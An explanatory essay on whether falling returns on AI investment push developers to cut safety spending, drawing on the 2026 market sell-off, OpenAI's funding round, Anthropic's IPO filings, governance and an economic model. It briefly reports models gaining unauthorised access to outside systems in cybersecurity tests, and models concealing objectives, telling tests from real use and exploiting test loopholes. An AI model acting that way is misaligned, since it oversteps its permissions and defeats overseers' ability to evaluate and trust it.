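# Commercial pressure on safety spending when returns on AI investment fall

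## What does it mean for returns on AI investment to fall, and has it happened?

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Besides selling these models, they do safety work, which means using money, staff time and computing power to find, prevent or limit harm from their systems, whether or not customers ask for it. Some of that harm would fall on third parties, who are outside the company and not its customers, and a company earns little by protecting people who do not pay it. Safety spending is therefore an obvious candidate for cuts when money runs short.

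People disagree about whether developers would cut safety spending if returns on AI investment fell. Some expect them to shrink their safety teams, rush out products to recover what they have spent, and compete on price. Others expect a shortage of money to slow the race between developers. Each developer gains by being first and so is tempted to take less care, but in a slower race, taking care would be less of a disadvantage. Both sides assume that returns have fallen or soon may, which is a vaguer claim than it seems.

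"Falling returns" can mean three things. Each increase in compute, the computing power used to train and run models, may improve the models by less than the last one did. Revenue may fail to cover what a company spent to earn it. Or investors may pay much less for AI companies and offer them less new money, which is called a correction. Any of these can happen without the others, and they affect safety budgets differently. A developer whose models improve slowly but sell well doesn't need to cut anything, while a developer with strong models but no cash may have to make cuts within months.

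### Smaller gains from more compute

Researchers describe the link between compute and a model's errors with a power law, which they call a scaling law. Let *E* be the reducible error, the part of a model's prediction error that more training could in principle remove, and let *C* be the compute used in training. With 0.1 as a round figure for the exponent,

*E* ∝ *C*^(−0.1)

Using ten times the compute multiplies *E* by 10^(−0.1), or about 0.79, which cuts the error by about a fifth. Each further tenfold increase cuts about a fifth of what remains, so halving the error takes a thousand times the compute. If the price of compute stayed the same and each new model used ten times as much, a developer that paid $100 million to train one model would pay $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion for the next three, and the error would fall by a smaller absolute amount each time.

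Diminishing returns of this sort have been part of the scaling laws from the start. They were present throughout the years of strong investor demand for AI, so a developer that acknowledges them is not revealing anything new. A breakdown in scaling would be new. It would mean that error fell more slowly than the curve predicts, so that ten times the compute removed, say, only a twentieth of it.

Cutting a model's error rate by a fifth does not necessarily make it a fifth more useful. Suppose that a model works through a job of 100 steps and that one mistake spoils the job. At an error rate of 1 per cent a step, it finishes 37 per cent of such jobs; at 0.8 per cent, it finishes 45 per cent. A modest gain in accuracy can make a product worth buying, or make no commercial difference if the customer needs 99 jobs in 100 done properly. The curve alone is therefore not enough to predict how much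 money the next model will bring in.

### Revenue that does not cover the spending

Most of the money in AI goes into chips and data centres. Accountants call spending on such long-lived assets capital expenditure, or capex. They spread the charge against profit over the years the asset is useful, and each year's share is called depreciation. The company must also earn the return its lenders and shareholders require, which is called the cost of capital.

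A company that spends $100 billion on chips that last five years, at a cost of capital of 8 per cent, must cover $20 billion a year in depreciation and $8 billion in returns to investors, or $28 billion in total. If half of each dollar of revenue is left after running costs such as electricity, the chips must bring in about $56 billion a year. This slightly overstates the revenue needed, because the capital tied up shrinks as the chips age. A level payment of about $25 billion a year would repay the $100 billion with 8 per cent interest, and would need about $50 billion of revenue.

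The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. The simple calculation gives $83 billion if better chips make the old ones worthless after three years, $64 billion if investors want 12 per cent instead of 8, and $93 billion if only 30 cents of each dollar remain after running costs. A company can therefore go from profit to loss without any change in the quality of its models, because hardware ages faster or because competitors cut their prices and customers keep the gain. Researchers' salaries, including those of safety researchers, are an additional expense unless the running costs already include them.

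A developer can avoid the capex by renting. It then usually signs a compute commitment, a contract to pay for future computing power whether or not it needs it, while the supplier buys the chips and bears the depreciation. Long contracts are cheaper per unit than short ones, so a fast-growing company has good reason to sign them. But if growth stops, the company can quickly cut only the costs outside the contract: wages, new projects, and any compute it had set aside for research.

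### The sell-off of autumn 2026

The Nasdaq Composite, a share index weighted towards technology companies, set a record on 6 October 2026 and ended the month 7.8 per cent below it, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*. On 5 November it fell 5.5 per cent to close at 24,315, about 12 per cent below the record, The Next Web reported. Losses that day were concentrated in companies tied to building AI data centres, according to AP's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026). On 4 December the index closed slightly lower, at 24,186.78, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026).

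Chip makers did worse. Their shares fell by more than 10 per cent in both October and November, a combined loss of at least 19 per cent and the first time since 2008 that they had fallen so far two months in a row (Ehsan, 2026, *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*). The PHLX Semiconductor index, which tracks the sector, had risen so much earlier in the year that on 2 December it was still 35.9 per cent above its level at the end of 2025 (EconoTimes, 2026, *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop*). It climbed back above 10,000 on 3 December, then lost 6.4 per cent the next day (Ehsan, 2026, *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%*).

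Much of this had little to do with what AI earns. *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that traders on 4 December were reacting to OpenAI's revenue, but also to weak employment figures and a possible delay in the quarterly accounts of Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips. The day before, senators had questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the suspected diversion of its chips. Nvidia's shares had jumped 31 per cent in one day in late November on his return to the post, according to headlines in *美股半导体股跌幅扩大* (2026), from the Chinese financial newspaper 每日经济新闻. Interest rates also contributed. Xinhua put the yield on ten-year US government bonds at 5.02 per cent, and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise its rate again within days. Higher rates lower the price of shares whose profits lie far in the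 future, and they raise the cost of capital in the sum above.

Some investors nevertheless had doubts about revenue. *Can soaring AI avoid a crash landing?* (Mathis, 2026) describes investors in late October who were pulling back funding and wanted evidence that their money would pay off, though it also quotes a JPMorgan strategist who thought they were merely learning to tell one AI company from another. *New Analysis Finds Signs the AI Bubble Is About to Blow* (Wilkins, 2026) summarises a report by the Open Markets Institute, a Washington think tank, which warned that financiers were repackaging data-centre debt and selling it to pension funds, much as they had done with risky mortgages before 2008. Debt matters here because lenders can demand payment from a company that earns too little, which can push it into default, whereas shareholders only see their shares lose value.

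None of this is evidence that scaling broke down. Models kept improving fast through 2026, in fields from software engineering to research mathematics, while the shares fell. The closest thing to a sign of trouble is the muted response to OpenAI's GPT-6.2, which Xinhua linked to two months of flat revenue. But a product can disappoint because a rival's is as good. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) blamed Anthropic's slower third quarter partly on models that users liked less than the competition, and named OpenAI's Astra as the impressive one. A few months later, OpenAI missed its target. Customers moving back and forth between developers is good evidence about competition but very weak evidence about how error changes with compute.

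The episode was therefore a correction, caused partly by worries about revenue, and it was uneven. OpenAI struggled to raise new money, while Anthropic raised more in its initial public offering than any company before it.

### OpenAI's funding round

In September 2026 OpenAI tried to raise $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. In late October it cut the valuation to $1.25 trillion, and on 30 October the Financial Times reported that it had also cut its fundraising target to about $20 billion, after some investors reduced their commitments. According to Dina's account, OpenAI wanted to finish raising the money before Anthropic sold shares to the public, because the two companies draw on similar investors.

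OpenAI had not completed the funding round by the start of December. It had secured about $11 billion in a first close and given investors more time, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*, an account of further Financial Times reporting. OpenAI also postponed its initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public, from 2026 to the first half of 2027, according to Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*.

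OpenAI's accounts, so far as outsiders know them, make the investors' hesitation easy to understand. Its annualised revenue, which is roughly the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, was about $50 billion at the end of November. *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (The Brussels Times, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that this was nearly 20 per cent below the company's internal target for the quarter. It is also less than the $56 billion that $100 billion of chips would have to earn in the example above. The company made an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in one quarter, which *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) notes is more than Anthropic's operating losses over its entire existence. Revenue of $50 billion a year is $12.5 billion a quarter, so OpenAI was spending more than two dollars for each dollar that came in.

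At that pace a full $20 billion would cover between four and five months of losses. The money could last longer, because an operating loss can include costs that take no cash, such as shares given to staff, and OpenAI had already raised $122 billion earlier in the year. The company said its annualised revenue grew 70 per cent during the third quarter, and it forecast that yearly revenue would rise from $35 billion in 2026 to $105 billion in 2027. Flat sales in October and November make that forecast look hard to meet. All these numbers come from the company's own statements or from unnamed people who spoke to reporters, since OpenAI is a private company and does not publish the accounts that a listed company must file. Investors had complained about this, because in September OpenAI gave them an annualised figure nearly $20 billion below the one it had given a month before.

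### Anthropic's finances as filed

There is more solid information about Anthropic, which had to disclose its finances to sell shares. It published its prospectus, a form called an S-1, on 26 October 2026, and added third-quarter results on 2 November. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year. That figure is not very informative, because $72.4 billion of it was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. When the company's value rises, so does the value of the notes, and accountants must book the increase as a loss although no cash leaves the company.

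The operating figures describe the business better. In the first half, Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million on revenue of $16.3 billion, and its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) covers the amended filing, which allows a comparison of the latest two quarters.

| Anthropic, 2026 | Second quarter | Third quarter |
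|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6bn | $17.0bn |
| Growth on the quarter before | 144% | 47% |
| Operating expenses | $10.6bn | $17.5bn |
| Operating profit or loss | $974m profit | $567m loss |
| Margin as adjusted by the company | 19% | 15% |

Anthropic said it returned to a loss mainly because it bought compute at short notice, which cost much more than compute under its multi-year contracts. It also booked $2 billion of non-cash charges for a scheme that matches employees' donations, and without those it would have made an operating profit. Its revenue grew by 47 per cent in three months, which does not suggest commercial failure. But growth had slowed sharply, and the company warned investors that it would slow further, possibly by a lot.

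Anthropic's cash position is strong. At the end of June it held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, out of $141.1 billion raised since its founding, according to a newsletter analysis of the filing (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives a lower figure, $122 billion. By the end of September, Anthropic's liquidity had reached $146.6 billion, including cash and an available credit line.

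Anthropic has, however, made large compute commitments. Its capex in the first half was only $482 million because it rented nearly everything, but by the November filing it had promised to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. That is about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. Tully examined seven contracts worth $630 billion and found that Anthropic could not cancel 70 per cent of that value, or $441 billion. Anthropic has also begun buying chips for data centres that others run, which adds to its own capex.

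AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that $70 billion of Anthropic's bill is due within twelve months. In the second quarter, Anthropic spent 48 cents on compute and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue, down from $2.51 at the start of 2025. To keep to 48 cents while paying $70 billion, it would need about $146 billion of revenue over the year, which would require revenue to grow by about a third every quarter. That is slower than it grew in the third quarter, but faster than almost any company of its size has sustained. This test is somewhat too strict, because part of the $70 billion may buy equipment that will last several years. A shortfall also wouldn't put Anthropic out of business soon, since it could pay the whole year's bill from cash in hand.

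Anthropic has since added to that cash by going public. On 17 November its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offered 825 million shares at an expected price of $70 to $78, nearly all of them sold by the company rather than by earlier shareholders. Demand was high enough for it to sell about 980 million at $83. The shares began trading on 19 November, and the sale raised $81.3 billion, the most of any IPO, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reported that they opened at $111.50 and closed the first day at just over $97, as the main US indexes touched seven-month lows. Five days later they were trading at about $80, below the offer price, according to a headline in 每日经济新闻.

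The correction affected even this successful offering. The offer price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, whereas Tully had reported expectations of $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion only a few weeks earlier. The lower valuation hardly affects the company's ability to pay its bills, because it keeps the money it raised even if the share price later falls. A fall would, however, reduce what it could raise per share in its next sale.

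### Companies with income from elsewhere

Google, Microsoft and Meta can pay for AI out of what their other businesses earn, mainly advertising for Google and Meta, and software and cloud services for Microsoft. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell 12 per cent on 29 October after it reported its results, but this did not affect its ability to pay for its data centres. A falling share price leaves a company with less cash only if it was about to sell shares. OpenAI was about to sell shares, and it has no official credit rating that would let it borrow cheaply instead.

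A correction can quickly force cuts at a company that depends on new funding, even if its products are selling. At a company with other income, the effect depends on what managers choose to do. Shareholders may press them to spend less on AI, and staff paid partly in shares may become dissatisfied, but nobody can demand the money back. These companies have more reason to fear a revenue shortfall, because they own so much of the hardware. Chips bought in a good year keep reducing profit until they are fully depreciated, whatever customers pay in the meantime. Other income also doesn't protect a safety team if managers decide that the AI division must cover its own costs.

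AI developers and the companies that supply their computing power also depend on each other. Parekh's list of Anthropic's commitments includes about $161 billion in leases for Google-designed chips, supplied through the chip maker Broadcom, and about $115 billion with Google's cloud business. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. When news of OpenAI's missed target spread on 4 December, companies that rent out computing power had some of the sharpest share price falls. Oracle's shares reached their lowest price in more than three years, and CoreWeave's also dropped sharply. If a developer could not pay for the capacity it had reserved, its supplier would be left with a depreciating data centre and no tenant.

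## What do AI companies spend on safety, and what do they get for it?

A developer short of cash can quickly cut only spending that isn't committed under long-term contracts, which includes most safety work. How much a cut would hurt the company depends on the work. Companies use "safety" to describe both spending that wins customers within weeks and spending that protects people who aren't its customers from harm that may be years away.

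### Who benefits from safety work

Product safety is work that customers pay for directly. A bank that builds a customer-service assistant on a developer's model will pay for reliability, security and content filtering because it wants the assistant to answer correctly, keep account details private and avoid obscene replies. Company protection keeps the developer itself out of trouble, and includes testing models before release, complying with the law and responding to incidents. Public protection mainly benefits third parties, or benefits the company too late for it to count on the gain. It includes alignment research, which aims to make models do what people intend even when nobody can check their work, and tests for catastrophic risk, such as testing whether a model could help a novice build a biological weapon.

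| | Who gains most | What the company notices if it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Product safety | Customers | Complaints and lost contracts, often within months |
| Company protection | The developer | Nothing, until an accident, a lawsuit or an inspection |
| Public protection | People outside the company, often years later | Possibly nothing at all |

Suppose a safety project costs $10 million and would prevent $50 million of harm on average. If the harm would fall on customers, who would demand refunds or leave, the developer might bear $40 million of it, so the project would save the developer four times what it cost. If the harm would fall on strangers, and courts would make the developer pay for a tenth of it, the project would save the developer only $5 million, and a developer that counts only its own money would turn it down.

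When money is short, companies also favor safety work that brings quick returns. A company with a year's cash left will keep the content filter that a customer has written into a contract, because the customer pays this quarter. It has less reason to fund alignment research that proves useful only in 2031, because the benefit will go to whoever owns the company by then. Company protection is less exposed to cuts than public protection, because a developer that skips a legal duty risks a fine, but managers can underfund testing and incident response for a while without visible consequences.

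Dismissing a safety team saves little money. If 200 researchers cost $1 million each a year, they cost $200 million in total. OpenAI lost that much about every day and a half in the quarter when it lost $13.5 billion. A developer that spends $10 billion a year on research compute and gives a fifth of it to safety could instead use that $2 billion of compute to serve customers or train its next model. Managers under pressure therefore have much more reason to cut a safety team's compute than its staff.

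Many projects belong to more than one of these groups. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train a system on people's judgements of its behaviour, because some goals are too hard to write down as a formula. OpenAI later used this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, to build ChatGPT. The method came out of alignment research, and it became one of the main reasons customers found chatbots usable.

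Anthropic disclosed in its share prospectus that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Better isolation of models during tests would protect those organisations, and it would also protect Anthropic from lawsuits and from losing customers' trust.

The overlap between safety research and product work lets researchers defend their budgets by pointing to products their work might improve. It also lets a company relabel product work as safety research. If money is short for long enough, the projects that survive will probably be those with a commercial use, even if total spending labelled "safety" stays the same.

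### What companies have disclosed

US accounting rules require a company to report its total spending on research and development but not the share spent on safety, so a developer's accounts do not show its safety budget. The figures below come from company statements, former staff and outside estimates. They are unaudited, use different definitions, and predate the growth of 2026.

The best-known figure is OpenAI's pledge, made in July 2023, to give a new team 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years. The team was to work on "superalignment", meaning the control of AI systems much more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who led its alignment research, were to run it. The pledge did not cover compute secured later, and OpenAI went on buying more. If its total grew tenfold, the company could keep the pledge in full by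 giving the team only about 2 per cent of its compute.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved their Superalignment team. Leike wrote that his group had sometimes struggled for compute and that safety had taken a back seat to products. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to the 20 per cent of compute it was promised and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. The report is credible because several people gave the same account, although they had no usage records to show.

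That summer, after US senators asked whether OpenAI would honour the pledge, the company answered that the 20 per cent had always covered safety work across the whole organisation. Sam Altman, its chief executive, repeated this on social media. If that includes content filtering and pre-release testing, OpenAI could reach 20 per cent while doing hardly any of the long-term research it described in 2023. OpenAI did not disclose its total compute or list the projects that counted, so outsiders could not check this version of the pledge any better than the original.

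Figures for staff are just as patchy. Anthropic wrote in May 2024 that about 8 per cent of its employees worked in areas related to security. Much of this work is product safety and company protection, since the theft of a model would hurt Anthropic first, though the thief could then use it against other people. In August 2024 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported that its team on long-term safety had grown by 39 per cent in 2023 and by 37 per cent so far that year. These growth rates do not show whether safety researchers were becoming a larger share of the laboratory's staff. In the same month Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on long-term risks at OpenAI remained.

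Outside estimates cover the whole field, not just companies. In 2025 Stephen McAleese added up the staff of known organisations, including universities and charities, and estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and 500 on policy and other non-technical safety work. In Science in 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues estimated that 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications were about safety, and urged companies to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. Publication counts are a poor guide to company spending, because companies keep much of their research private and one paper may use a thousand times as much compute as another.

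Headcounts are also becoming a less informative measure of safety work. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A developer can now expand its safety work without hiring, or keep all its safety researchers but give them too little compute to do much.

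Testing whether a shortage of money reduces safety spending requires a measure that is defined the same way before and after the shortage. No such data is public. Outsiders hear about resignations and closed teams, but they rarely learn that a manager has moved chips from one project to another, so the public evidence probably misses some of the largest cuts.

Even a complete budget would not show how much safety the money bought. In the second edition of an assessment that governments commissioned after their 2023 summit on AI safety, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that reliable testing before release had become harder. Models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the test. Anthropic has warned investors, Nolan reported, that its models have become better at concealing their objectives or behaviour, and that its ability to measure how well aligned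 they are may decline as a result. A developer could therefore hold its safety spending constant and get less for it each year.

Companies also prefer to report what they do rather than what it achieves. Anthropic must publish a periodic statement on how it has served the people its conduct affects, but Chakravorti (2026), a dean at Tufts University, complains in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that its disclosures describe effort rather than results. He argues that the IPO prospectus covers the risks AI poses to Anthropic's shareholders but omits the risks its products pose to everyone else. He proposes a second document for the public, which would have to show, for instance, who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it.

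### Reasons to spend on safety

Business customers give AI companies their most dependable reason to spend on safety. If a model leaks a hospital's records, the hospital has to answer to its patients and the regulator, so it has good reason to screen its suppliers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models this formally. Firms that build on an AI model bear costs when it is unsafe, so its provider can charge them more for access to a safer one, and competition among those firms generally leads the provider to invest more in safety. This explains product safety well, but it does not cover harm that costs the customer nothing. The paper's main model also has only one provider, whereas real customers can switch.

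Some customers would also rather have fewer safeguards. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, said Anthropic and OpenAI face growing competition from open Chinese models that will probably answer anything. She wondered whether the two companies would "start to rethink some of those guardrails" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*).

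Fear of lawsuits and reputational damage also gives companies a reason to spend on safety, with similar gaps. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) uses the economics of product safety to explain why companies spend too little when customers cannot tell how safe a product is, or when customers' losses do not lead to lost sales, a worse reputation, fines or damages for the company. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, separates accidents that hurt a product's buyers from those that hurt outsiders. Buyers can punish a careless company by leaving, but outsiders can only sue, and a company cannot pay out more than it owns. A firm with $20 billion in assets therefore stands to lose the same amount in a disaster that causes $20 billion in damage as in one that causes $2 trillion.

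Trout proposes compulsory insurance for catastrophes, with the insurer checking how careful developers are. He works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so he has a stake in the idea, although the company did not fund the research. Anthropic's prospectus suggests such cover would be hard to buy. According to the passage Nolan quotes, any single insurer, and possibly the whole insurance industry, may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

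The law requires some safety work, but Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that most efforts to manage AI risk were still voluntary. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frameworks describing how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. A company can usually change its own framework.

Recruiting gives developers another reason to spend on safety, because many AI researchers care about it and the best can choose where to work. This reason weakens in a downturn, because if rivals stop hiring, a developer can disappoint its researchers with less risk of losing them. A company can also get some of the recruiting benefit from a reputation for safety alone. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which critics of Anthropic published at the time of its IPO in November 2026, accuses the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while weakening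 its pledges.

Finally, some executives believe the danger is real. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 per cent, according to Nolan. Someone who believes that has reason to spend money on safety even if the company never earns it back. But Anthropic's founders also believed that the company could lead on safety only if it led in technology and sales, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). An executive who believes this could cut alignment research in a bad year to keep up with competitors, and sincerely regard the cut as good for safety.

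These incentives encourage product safety but do a poor job of protecting the public, which economists call a market failure. Bengio and colleagues list market failures among the obstacles to managing AI risk, and the first edition of their assessment, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), explains why. Many of the possible harms are externalities, like pollution, because they may fall on society instead of the developer. Developers must pay for prevention now, while its benefits are uncertain and lie in the future. Developers also have high fixed costs, low costs for each extra customer, and products that become more valuable as more people use them. Firms in highly competitive markets of this type tend to invest too little in safety, and a developer that commits to strict standards when its competitors don't may fall behind. The first edition notes that empirical evidence on the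 effect of externalities is scarce, so for AI this argument still rests mostly on theory and on other industries.

Trout adds that developers mostly have to pay for safety research up front and that its results spill over to competitors. If a new technique costs $10 million to develop and would save each of five developers $4 million, together they would save $20 million, but none would pay for it alone, and each would prefer to wait and copy it. Reputation creates the same problem, because a serious accident at one developer would damage the whole industry, including the companies that had been careful. Both problems exist even when money is plentiful, but a shortage makes them worse, because developers that could once afford to fund work that also benefits their competitors no longer can.

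### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic is a useful case because it had to put its promises about safety in a legal document, its prospectus. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes its unusual legal structure as "consistent with our commitment to artificial intelligence (“AI”) safety and responsibility". Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of responsibly developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. They may therefore choose a safer course that earns less. Mowshowitz titled one part of his commentary on the filing "Anthropic Does Not Fully Maximize Profits", but he also thought the company was playing down its willingness to pay real costs for safety to sound like a normal business.

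The company was more open about the pressure in the other direction. It told investors that its success depends largely on having the best frontier models, and that the models' abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures, Mills reported.

Control is split between the founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust elects three of the seven directors. Shareholders elect three more, and a special share gives the founders 50.1 per cent of those votes, so the founders can fill all three seats. The trust also nominates the seventh director, but nobody can appoint or remove that person without the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control, according to Ortutay. The trust therefore formally chooses a majority of the board, but it can count on only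 three seats in a dispute with the founders.

Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but he thinks its members are good at corporate governance rather than AI safety.

Critics conclude that none of this forces the company to do anything for safety. Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor whom Ortutay interviewed, notes that the trust cannot direct everyday decisions. If it disagrees with the directors, it has to remove them, and it may be unable to remove a majority. Delaware law supports the critics. Only shareholders with a minimum holding can sue over the balance the directors strike, and courts will accept an informed decision by directors with no personal interest unless no sensible businessperson would approve of it. The third parties the duty is supposed to protect cannot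 sue to enforce it.

If cash ran short, Anthropic's suppliers could sue for payment, but nobody could sue to make the company continue its alignment research. Mills reported Anthropic's warning that missing certain obligations could trigger defaults on others. A board that cut the research to avoid a default could easily argue that it had properly balanced the competing interests.

The defenders' best point is that a public benefit corporation permits its directors to weigh considerations other than price. Gadinis argues that if Twitter had been an ordinary company whose directors distrusted Elon Musk, they would still have had to accept an offer so far above their advisers' valuation, whereas a public benefit corporation could have had to weigh other considerations. The founders' votes at Anthropic give similar freedom. Investors who bought shares in November cannot vote out the board for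 spending too much on safety, however far the price falls. But the same votes would protect the founders if they decided to spend less.

Gadinis also expects that a listed company will face more questions and will answer them, partly to gain investors' trust. Investors are less certain to ask about safety budgets, and those who do may want to know why the budgets are so large.

Anthropic's conduct is better evidence than its structure. It refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump then announced in February 2026 that he had directed federal agencies to stop using them. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits the company with doing things he appreciates "at substantial cost" and calls its safety culture relatively strong but inadequate. The refusal shows that Anthropic's leaders will give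 up revenue on principle. But sales were growing very fast at the time, and refusing a customer's demands is different from paying year after year for research that no customer wants.

Anthropic has also pledged at least 5 per cent of its stock to a public benefit fund, and its founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Five per cent of the company was worth about $75 billion at the offer price. But "public benefit" can cover much more than AI safety. A gift of shares also loses value when the share price falls, which is when the company is most likely to cut its own safety spending.

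Anthropic will accept outside evaluators working inside the company, but Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that it will not slow its frontier development on its own, because it considers slowing down useless unless the whole industry does the same. He also reports that its core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. This gives the company a strong reason to put research compute into making models more capable, especially in a year when it cannot buy enough for everything.

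## What does economic theory predict for a single company short of money?

A company short of money has less to spend on testing and research, and usually less future profit to lose in an accident. It may also lose less by postponing a launch if customers and investors are no longer impatient for it. Economists have mostly studied these effects one at a time, often for polluters, airlines or ordinary borrowers. A small model of one developer makes it possible to compare them.

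### One company's choice

A developer has trained a new AI model and must decide how much safety effort, *s*, to put in before releasing it. Each unit of effort costs *c* directly, in wages and compute, and *d* in revenue lost because the release comes later. With no effort, the release would cause a ruinous accident with probability *p*₀. Each unit of effort removes about 63 per cent of whatever risk remains, so *s* units bring the probability down to *p*₀e^(−*s*). An accident would cost the company *V*, which is its future value plus whatever it could be made to pay. The company chooses *s* to make this total as small as possible:

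(*c* + *d*)*s* + *p*₀e^(−*s*)*V*

Here (*c* + *d*)*s* is the price of care, and the rest is the average loss from accidents. More effort pays until the cost of one more unit, *c* + *d*, equals the average loss it would prevent, *p*₀e^(−*s*)*V*. The best effort is therefore

*s* = ln(*p*₀*V* / (*c* + *d*))

and the chance of an accident that remains is (*c* + *d*)/*V*. If *p*₀*V* is smaller than *c* + *d*, the company makes no effort at all.

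The figures below are illustrative, and nobody has estimated them for a real developer. *p*₀ is 10 per cent, and money is in billions of dollars.

| | *V* | *c* | *d* | Best effort | Direct spending on safety | Accident chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 100 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 0.30 | 0.5% |
| Value and cost of delay both fall by 60% | 40 | 0.1 | 0.16 | 2.7 | 0.27 | 0.65% |
| Only the cost of delay falls | 100 | 0.1 | 0.16 | 3.6 | 0.36 | 0.26% |
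| Value falls and the company needs cash now | 40 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 2.25% |

The accident chance falls only if the price of care, *c* + *d*, falls by a larger proportion than *V*. People who expect a slump to make developers more careful are in effect predicting the third row, where developers are in less of a hurry but still have plenty to lose, while those who expect cuts to safety spending are predicting the fourth.

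When *V* and *d* both fall by 60 per cent, the company becomes slightly less careful, because engineers' wages and compute prices have not fallen. To keep the accident chance at 0.5 per cent, *d* would have to fall by three-quarters, to 0.1. Cheaper compute would also help by lowering *c*.

Direct spending is a poor guide to the risk. Between the base case and the third row, spending rises by only about $60 million, yet the chance of an accident roughly halves, mostly because the company waits longer before release. In the fourth row, spending halves and the chance of an accident is four and a half times as high.

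### What debt does to a good reputation

Customers can seldom check the quality of a complicated product before buying it, so they rely on its maker's record. A company that skimps on quality saves money now but loses customers later. It has reason to keep its standards up only while those customers' future business is worth more than the saving. *V* includes the value of that business.

Borrowing can weaken this incentive. Maksimovic and Titman (1991) showed in *Financial Policy and Reputation for Product Quality* that in certain situations debt makes a firm less able to offer high quality credibly, which lowers its value. Lenders have first claim on the profits from a good reputation, so the owners lose less if they damage it. Suppose the developer in the base case owes $60 billion. The business is still worth $100 billion, but the owners' share is $40 billion. If they count only their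 own losses, they will choose 2.1 units of effort instead of 3.0. The chance of an accident rises to 1.25 per cent, although the products, customers and cost of delay are unchanged.

Maksimovic and Titman also found that debt may strengthen a firm's promise of quality if its assets would sell for a high price in liquidation. The likely reason is that the owners of a debt-free firm could ruin its reputation, sell its assets and keep the money, whereas lenders to an indebted firm would take most of the proceeds. Google owns data centres that it could sell or rent out, but Anthropic and other developers that rent their compute have much less to sell. Trout notes that intangible assets such as algorithms often lose most of their value in a default, while staff can leave. The exception therefore probably does not apply to these developers. Their long compute commitments also work much like debt,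 because suppliers are paid before owners.

This reasoning depends on customers eventually noticing poor quality and blaming the right company, so it protects strangers much less than it protects customers.

### The temptation to gamble

Under limited liability, shareholders can lose only what they have invested. Jensen and Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976) made the resulting conflict between owners and lenders a central part of the economics of companies. Owners keep the gains from a risky project while lenders bear much of the loss, so owners of an indebted company may favour risks that make the company as a whole worse off.

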